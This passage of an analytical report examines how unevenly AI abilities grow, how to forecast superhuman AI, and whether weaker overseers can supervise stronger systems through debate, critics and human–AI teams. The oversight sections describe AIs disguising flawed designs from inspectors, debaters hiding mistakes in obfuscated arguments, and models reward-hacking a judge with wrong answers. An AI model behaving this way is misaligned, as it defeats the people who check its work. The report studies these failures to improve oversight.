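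Krakauer also subtracts the general factor. Most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But most of that average comes from the arithmetic of the subtraction. If five tests count about equally towards a factor, removing it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, so their average correlation has to be about −0.25. The individual correlations are better evidence of specialisation. Competition mathematics and advanced science are still positively correlated (+0.59), as are school arithmetic and programming (+0.53), while school arithmetic and advanced science have a strong negative correlation (−0.80).

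The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study from 2023 that found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and another from the same year that found only one. The number of factors depends on which models and tests a study includes, and all of these tests cover things that language models can at least attempt.

### Why one factor doesn't make a profile even

Suppose a single factor completely determines two abilities. Each time the factor rises by 1, the first ability rises by 1 and the second by 0.5.

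| Factor | First ability | Second ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The two abilities correlate perfectly, and the factor accounts for 100% of the variation, yet the gap between them grows from 2 to 10. If the best human scores 2 at both, the AI matches or exceeds the best human at both once the factor reaches 4, when its score at the first ability is already twice the human's. When the factor reaches 20, the AI leads by 18 at the first ability and 8 at the second.

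A child's body grows in a similar way. Legs and heads both get bigger with age, so their sizes correlate strongly across children of different ages. But legs grow much more, so an adult has different proportions from a baby.

Factor analysis can't reveal this kind of gap if it first puts all the tests on the same scale, as Krakauer's does. Each test's scores then have the same average and spread, so an ability that grows twice as fast as another looks identical to it. In Krakauer's data, the original scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year in general knowledge and 34 in competition mathematics, although the five core tests count almost equally towards the general factor. These rates are hard to compare, though, because models had less room to improve on the knowledge test.

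Epoch AI similarly notes that a small rise in its own index can greatly raise a model's expected score on one benchmark and barely change it on another. This is because each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that relates index value to expected score, and some curves are much steeper than others. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

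A general factor is equally compatible with an even profile. If both abilities in the example grew by 1 per unit, the gap would never change. The factor is evidence that abilities rise together, but how even they stay depends on the slopes.

Why the factor exists also matters. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that improves it improves everything else. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each one. Test scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' large spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence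 for it.

The difference between the deep and contingent worlds could grow above human level. In the deep world, a weak ability would keep improving along with the rest, though at its own rate, while in the contingent world it would improve only as long as someone paid for it. Customers might stop paying for better accounting once an AI was comfortably better than any human accountant, but keep paying for every improvement in chip design or code-breaking. Accounting ability would then stop improving while the others continued, even if they had all risen together for years.

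### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, measures ability in a unit that allows some comparison between domains. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR times people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)))

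where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, *β* was about 0.6 on average. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks, and its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks.

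| Domain | Time horizon of the best models in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving cars | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

The method fails on the video tests because longer videos didn't make the questions much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, but that doesn't mean it had the ability of a person who could work for 1,000 minutes.

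Even within computer work, AI's abilities varied widely. Epoch AI cites simple tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded at about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded at just over 40%. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

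The same report describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Timing long tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

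A long horizon is also less impressive than it may sound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the human standard is closer to a new employee or an outside contractor than to someone who knows the project well. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### How far behind the slower ability is

If two horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them converts into a delay. Suppose that the faster domain's horizon is now *h*, the slower domain's is *h*/*R*, and both double every *d* months. After *L* months, the slower horizon has grown to (*h*/*R*) × 2^(*L*/*d*). It reaches *h*, where the faster one is today, when 2^(*L*/*d*) = *R*, so

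*L* = *d* × log₂ *R*

With *R* = 50 and *d* = 3.6 months, the lag is 3.6 × 5.64, or about 20 months. The value of 50 is METR's rough estimate for computer use in March 2025, and the gap may be quite different now. With the four-month doubling time METR found then, the lag is about 23 months, which agrees with METR's statement that computer use was about two years behind.

The faster ability keeps growing during those twenty months, so it is at 50 times human level when the slower one reaches human level. If human level means completing a project that takes a skilled person a month, then by the time the AI can do this in the slower domain, it can complete projects in the faster one that would take a skilled person just over four years. An AI that has just become superhuman at everything would therefore be very uneven.

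The calculation assumes, among other things, that human level corresponds to the same horizon in both domains. If people in the slower domain rarely do tasks that take longer than a tenth of that time, the AI has less far to go, so the relevant ratio is 5 instead of 50 and the lag is about 8 months.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length is about as hard as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found otherwise. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If other domains also have a range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises, a lagging ability could cross it quickly and arrive sooner than the formula predicts.

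Errors in the horizons have a limited effect on the lag because the formula uses a logarithm. If *R* is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the lag changes by only about four months.

The assumption of equal doubling times matters far more. If the faster domain doubles every *d*₁ months and the slower one every *d*₂, and human level is *M* times the faster domain's current horizon, the lag is

*L* = *d*₂ log₂ *R* + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) log₂ *M*

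Here are the results for *R* = 50, *d*₁ = 3.6 and *M* = 8. In every row, the faster ability reaches human level after about 11 months.

| Doubling time of the slower ability | When it reaches human level | Lag | How far past human level the faster ability is by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months | 21 months | 10 months | 7 times |
| 3.6 months | 31 months | 20 months | 50 times |
| 7.2 months | 62 months | 51 months | About 20,000 times |

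If the slower ability takes twice as long to double, the lead at the moment of crossing rises from 50 to 20,000. With the 20-month doubling time of self-driving cars, the lead would be more than 30 trillion. Extending these curves very far is unrealistic, because the faster ability would run out of data, money or room to improve long before its lead grew that large.

A lagging ability can also improve suddenly. On the computer-use test with the shortest horizons, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures. A gap caused by one missing skill may close in a single release, whatever the ability's earlier doubling time. However, METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

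The "50 times" is a ratio of task lengths, not of skill. No one could check a claim about four-year projects until four years had passed. The formula is best for estimating the order of magnitude of a delay, and is a poor guide to exactly how a superhuman AI's abilities would vary across domains.

### Evidence from AI research

AI research is a useful test of whether abilities rise together, because several companies have measured how well AI does different parts of the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

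Both kinds of task take people about the same time, so their length doesn't explain the difference. The odds of success are 3.8 to 1 for monitoring and 1 to 3 for serving code, a ratio of about 11. If METR's average slope of 0.6 applied here, the horizons would be about 16 times apart, a lag of a little over 14 months. The calculation is rough, and the gap would be larger if the slope were gentler, as it may well be for messy real work. But it suggests that lags of a year or more can exist within a single job at a single company.

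Judgement seems to lag further. METR's November update included tasks without automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's account of the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The results did not surprise Kapoor, who had recently described a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks.

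Judgement was behind in these results, but it may still have been improving, and Kinniment and colleagues found progress on hard-to-score tasks too. "Useful to METR's staff" is also a demanding standard, and many evaluations that people propose would presumably fail it. The lag formula applies if judgement is on the same path as coding but some years behind, but the gap will widen if judgement has a longer doubling time.

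Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. By the lag formula, a factor of 33 corresponds to a lag of about 18 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If so, performance on real work is falling further behind performance on benchmarks, and a forecast that assumes a fixed lag would be too optimistic.

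But an 80% threshold may exaggerate the difference. Suppose one in ten of the tasks researchers give an agent is impossible, perhaps because the necessary data don't exist. An agent that completes 85% of the possible tasks succeeds at only 76.5% of all tasks, so it misses the threshold however short the tasks are. Benchmark designers usually remove impossible tasks.

The companies differ on whether AI has sped up research as a whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in November, The News International reported on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

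Uneven abilities can explain how AI might write most of the code without greatly speeding up research. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes only the coding ten times faster, the whole project gets about 1.6 times faster.

The estimated effect is larger at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

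If AI research makes all progress twice as fast, the doubling time in the earlier example falls to 1.8 months and the lag to about 10 months. When the slower ability reaches human level, the faster one is still 50 times past it. Faster progress therefore shortens the period in which the AI is below human level in some abilities, but it doesn't make those abilities any more even.

Progress may not speed up equally across abilities, though. If progress in software becomes twice as fast while an ability that depends on slow experiments keeps its old doubling time of 3.6 months, software ability will double twice as often as the slower one, as in the last row of the table. It will again be about 20,000 times past human level when the slower one reaches human level.

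### Forecasting the floor

A system becomes superhuman in every domain when it passes the best humans in the last remaining one, so a forecast of that date is a forecast of its capability floor. We can learn little from it about what the system will already have done with its leading abilities, as these two invented forecasts show.

| | Passes the best humans at hacking | In biology | At persuasion | At all three |
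|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 2034 | 2034 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Forecast B | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 | 2035 |

Both forecasts give 2035 as the year AI becomes superhuman at all three, but in forecast B it has been better than any human hacker since 2028. If its horizon in hacking then doubled only once a year, it would be 128 times the human level by 2035. Under forecast A, governments could reasonably spend the early 2030s preparing for one large change, whereas under forecast B most of the damage to computer security might come before 2030.

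Like the floor itself, the date depends on how many domains count, and a longer list can make it later but never earlier.

The general factor matters most for forecasts of when AI will pass human level in every domain. Suppose each of ten domains has a 90% chance of passing human level by 2040. If the ten were independent, the chance that all of them pass by then would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they always rose together, so that either all of them passed by 2040 or none did, it would be 90%. A forecaster who thinks each domain is likely to pass but treats them as unrelated will predict a date for all ten that is much too late if they depend on one underlying ability. The correlations in test scores support an estimate well above 35%, but they come from tests that AI companies choose to run and try to improve on, and the last domain to pass may be one that nobody tests.

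Toner criticises a well-known chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that plots AI ability as a single line. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. This implies that an AI has one level of ability, as though GPT-4 had the skills and limitations of a 17-year-old. But GPT-4 could answer far more questions about law and medicine than any high-school student, and it couldn't do many things that a preschooler can.

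Morris and colleagues more cautiously suggest that a system's general level of ability can give early warning of spikes in particular abilities, even while others lag. On this view, a rising average is a reason to test for dangerous abilities now instead of waiting until every weakness has gone.

### Forecasting the leading ability

A forecaster can instead follow the ability that is furthest ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest software horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about 5 hours.

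The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, running from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the forecast that Cotra had given up on. That figure comes from new and harder tasks, so it doesn't prove that the original forecast was right, but it shows that changing the tests can easily shift the estimate more than several months of progress.

A forecast of this kind gives people earlier warning than a floor date, but it can also mislead them into thinking that AI's other abilities will soon catch up. Someone who knew only that AI could do 27-hour programming tasks might expect it to plan a conference or judge a philosophical argument equally well.

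### Forecasting a milestone

A milestone is the point at which AI can do a particular job, usually one with large consequences. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* goes from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, then an AI researcher far beyond any human, and finally a superintelligence that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Only the last milestone is a forecast of the floor, meaning the AI's weakest ability. An AI can reach the earlier ones while it is still worse than people at many things that AI research doesn't require.

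The date of a milestone can depend heavily on how it is defined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when they worked unaided. These statements can both be true, because an intern works under supervision and needs to complete only some of the longer tasks. But a forecaster who had defined the milestone as reliable unaided work would not have counted it as reached.

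The date of a milestone doesn't determine when an AI's weakest ability will pass human level. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings at Anthropic made him much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He breaks that process into three stages: more capable AI has to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce more capable AI.

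The evidence is strongest for the first stage, where a moderate rise in capability led to a large increase in labour. The second stage is less certain because research also needs computing power for experiments. Research has already become about twice as fast without running short of computing power, but a shortage could still slow it later.

Davidson measures capability at each stage with Epoch's single index. This is enough to ask whether the loop keeps going, but not which abilities it would improve. An AI that doubled its index value every few months might be improving mostly in mathematics and programming, which its own research needs and whose results a computer can check.

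| Type of forecast | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | AI is superhuman in every domain | When the stronger abilities passed human level, and how far they have gone since |
| Leading ability | Cotra's forecast of the longest software horizon | Whether and when the weaker abilities follow |
| Milestone | OpenAI's automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Any ability that the job doesn't require |

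A more informative forecast would give a date for each of several abilities and estimate how far ahead the leaders are likely to be on each date. It would also better fit the future that Genewein and colleagues consider likely enough to prepare for, in which society faces a series of large changes as AI advances, rather than a single change when it reaches human level. For computer security, the important date might be when AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them. For medicine, it might be when AI can choose the right drug before a trial begins. The date when the same AI becomes better than everyone at an unrelated task, such as planning weddings, could matter very little to either field.

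## Whether weaker overseers could make use of unevenness

For people supervising an AI, when it surpasses them at a particular job may matter less than how their ability to spot bad work compares with the AI's ability to make bad work look right. An AI that was superhuman at everything would also be a better checker than any human, but people could still check its work, because checking is often easier than producing. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a couple of minutes, even one they would need an hour to solve. But a programmer can make a mistake in seconds that reviewers miss for years.

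### Two superhuman AIs with the same overseers

Scalable oversight uses a weaker judge to supervise a more capable AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model this as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to mislead it. Each side gets an Elo rating for its own role, so the AI's skill at misleading people can differ from its skill at the work itself.

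Suppose human inspectors review bridge designs by two AIs. The inspectors are evenly matched with the human who is best at disguising flawed designs, and both AIs are better than any human at engineering and at disguising flaws.

| | AI X | AI Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the best human engineer | 800 points | 300 points |
| Lead over the inspectors at disguising a flaw | 100 points | 600 points |
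| Chance that the inspectors catch one flawed design | 36% | 3% |
| Chance that they catch at least one of ten | 99% | 27% |

X is a much better engineer than Y and also much easier to supervise. The last row assumes that inspectors get a separate chance to catch each flawed design. Catching one may be enough to make them stop trusting the AI, so even a modest ability to check designs can be effective against X. System C from the report's first table has a similar profile, since it is far ahead of people at proofs and barely ahead at persuasion. But an AI's largest lead could just as well be in misleading its overseers, as Y's is.

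Engels and colleagues had language models play both roles in four games and measured how skill in each role grew with general ability. In Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, skill at detection grew faster than skill at deception. In debates, the judges improved while the debaters' ability to mislead them stayed about the same. In another game, the deceiving side gained more. More capable AI therefore doesn't always favor the same side, and the result for one kind of work doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

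### How debate could make checking easier

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the overseer by making two AIs compete. The AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing AIs chose which pixels to reveal.

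The theoretical case comes from the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited time can directly settle questions in a class called NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most experts believe is much larger. PSPACE includes working out who would win certain board games if both sides played perfectly.

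*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a debate could narrow a question. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI, the critic, claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by going through it step by step. The critic disputes one step, saying that the library of ready-made code it relies on doesn't work that way. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the program uses.

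Relying on a critic works if the critic can find the faulty step. In the "obfuscated arguments problem", a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, and the honest debater knows that one of the answers must be wrong but can't tell which. For example, a safety argument might contain 1,000 calculations that each take a day to check. One side gives the judge a detailed argument, and the other can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The problem arose on its own in early experiments.

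The 2018 theory avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest one always finds the flaw. Later methods make different assumptions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest debater can win with limited computation, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it has to write out its whole argument in a form that people could judge. The method therefore assumes that an honest argument of manageable length exists.

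In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own method, one AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and a second AI estimates how likely each is to be true. The first AI must then identify a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI can find a flaw, the second AI wins, so the first gains nothing by hiding a mistake where nobody can find it.

The method assumes that true claims have "stable" arguments, meaning ones that survive small errors in the estimates. An argument that depends on 50 independent steps all being true has a 61% chance of holding if each step is 99% likely, but only 36% if each is 98% likely. Such an argument isn't stable, and its author will tend to lose even if the argument is correct. Overseers who used this method would be safer from clever falsehoods, but they would also reject some true conclusions. They might miss the most with an AI whose best work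 consisted of long, unstable arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption but simplifies the rules. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it, and an AI says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the AI has misdescribed at least 17. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false description, and picking ten gives a better than 95% chance. But if the AI says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single false description could change the result, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Under the new rules, the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the AI that made it loses.

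Each paper's correctness might in turn depend on further claims. With 99 branches at each of four levels, there are about 96 million claims at the bottom. If each random pick has a one-in-four chance of leading towards an error, one pass through the four levels has a 1 in 256 chance of finding it, so fewer than 800 passes are enough for a 95% chance. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better on such problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

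*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript to reach the right decision. But the result may then depend on just a few human judgements. If a debate depends on one small question, and the judge gets such questions wrong a fifth of the time, the debate will produce the wrong answer just as often.

### Experiments with debate

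In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges in five experiments with 507 participants. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. Debate raised the share of people who chose the right answer from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the answers, accuracy didn't improve.

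The results support debate over one-sided advice, but 57.6% accuracy isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Weighted votes among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why results vary. A weaker AI judged a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in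 the other two pairings. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But if the rule holds, a critic superhuman at everything would easily meet the first condition with a human judge. Meeting the second would depend on whether people could and would check its claims, for example by running a program on the input the critic said would break it.

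*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers.

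But debate didn't automatically favour the truth. In early trials, the critic learned to write ever longer critiques, and their length swayed the judge so much that the critic won almost every time. A limit of 150 words or fewer restored the balance, but some valid criticisms need more space.

The judge's skill also seems to matter, even if the AI stays ahead. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against different AI judges in 12 combinations. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were misled less by the end (correlation −0.69). The data can't fully separate this from the effect of the gap between judge and model. Even a fairly strong judge accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

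### How a less accurate judge can improve a decision

An overseer can also help by making different mistakes from the AI. Suppose an AI would get 90 of 100 questions right on its own, including 12 of the 20 it is least sure about. It refers those 20 to a person, who answers them alone. The table compares two people who would each get 70 of the full 100 right.

| | Person whose mistakes differ from the AI's | Person who finds the same questions hard |
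|---|---|---|
| Right on the 20 referred questions | 14 | 8 |
| AI mistakes corrected | 6 | 2 |
| Right AI answers spoiled | 4 | 6 |
| Final score out of 100 | 92 | 86 |

Both people are much less accurate than the AI, but the first improves the result and the second makes it worse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) expresses this as a formula:

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + AI mistakes corrected − right AI answers spoiled

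*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) gives a real example. AI models and a panel of 48 experts evaluated 89 research pitches in management. The AI was right about 56 and the experts about 37, including 13 that the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew which side to believe would have been right about 69, or 78%, compared with the AI's 63%. But the AI was right about 32 pitches that the experts got wrong, so someone who always sided with the experts would have done much worse than the AI alone.

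The more accurate the AI becomes, the harder it is to improve on. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calculates how different two judges' errors must be before any rule based on their confidence can beat both. Two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time probably can't gain from such a rule if the correlation between their errors is 0.8, but they may if it is 0.4. As accuracy approaches 100%, the correlation has to approach zero. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that current models don't meet the conditions for a gain in forecasting, and that prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's did little to help.

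### What happens when people and AI work together

Weaker overseers can lose the opportunity to use an AI's unevenness as the AI improves. In chess, for example, teams of humans and programs did better than programs alone for some years. Suppose an early program chose the wrong move in 50 positions out of 1,000, and a human partner overruled it 40 times, rightly in 25 cases and wrongly in 15. The partner added a net ten good moves. If a later program chooses the wrong move in only two positions, a partner who plays as well as before and still overrules it 40 times can correct at most two moves and must spoil at least 38.

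A partner who knew exactly where a program was weak could keep helping it for longer. For example, someone who knew the kind of Go position that KataGo played badly could have stepped in only when one arose and left every other decision to the program.

Most people who work with a stronger AI have no such knowledge. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Human–AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Teams beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The second case would presumably always apply to an AI superhuman in every domain.

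Two tasks from one set of experiments show the contrast.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones also can't tell when the AI has misjudged a review.

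Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although these experiments can't show that the division of labour was the cause. Comparative advantage may make it easier to share work with an uneven AI, but people who take over part of the work aren't necessarily checking the rest.

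Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed the 2024 data and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no such feedback, teams performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. With both explanations and feedback, teams performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though that estimate is also consistent with no gain.

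Feedback requires someone to know the right answer. A radiologist may find out within weeks whether a shadow was a tumour, but an overseer may never learn whether a plan the AI advised against would have worked. Overseers could practise on questions with known answers, but what they learned about the AI might not hold for harder questions.

It may work better to keep the human's and the AI's judgements separate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that an AI's advice can make people's mistakes more like its own without changing their overall accuracy. People then agree with the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, which makes them less useful as a check. According to Berger and colleagues, statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often beats either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical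 diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models made the best diagnoses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that someone who used AI advice perfectly would never do worse for having it, so the losses in experiments come from how people use it.

### AIs that supervise other AIs

People might also have one superhuman AI check another's weaker abilities, but differences in profile help only if the two also make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far AI models' mistakes overlap. A simple version of the measure is

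similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also considers whether models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

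Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation arose because similar models were also more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy, each judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

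Different mistakes also helped in training. A larger model trained on a smaller one's answers improved from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, passing the smaller model's 79.2%. It gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes at the start. Part of the gain came from questions that the smaller model got right and the larger one would have missed even after training on correct answers. An overseer that is weaker overall can therefore still teach a stronger model something.

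The most worrying result is that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These were models from 2025 or earlier answering multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not continue above human level. If it does, other AIs will be least able to catch mistakes made by the most capable AIs, which are the ones people most need to check.

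When AIs share mistakes, their agreement can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose two AIs each get 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and people investigate whenever the AIs disagree. If the mistakes are independent, the AIs disagree on about 950 questions, and people miss about 25 where both are wrong. If 400 of the mistakes are shared, the AIs disagree on 200 questions, so people have less to investigate but miss 400 where both are wrong.

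A larger panel may add little. *SLMJury* (2026) combined the five best of a set of small AI judges into every possible jury of three. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the leading judges shared most of their mistakes. Its formula for the variation in a panel's error implies that *K* judges whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth only

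*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. If the correlation is 0.8, three judges are worth 1.15 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.25. Diversity may matter more than size. When similar judges discussed a case, Carro and colleagues found that a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the opposite was true.

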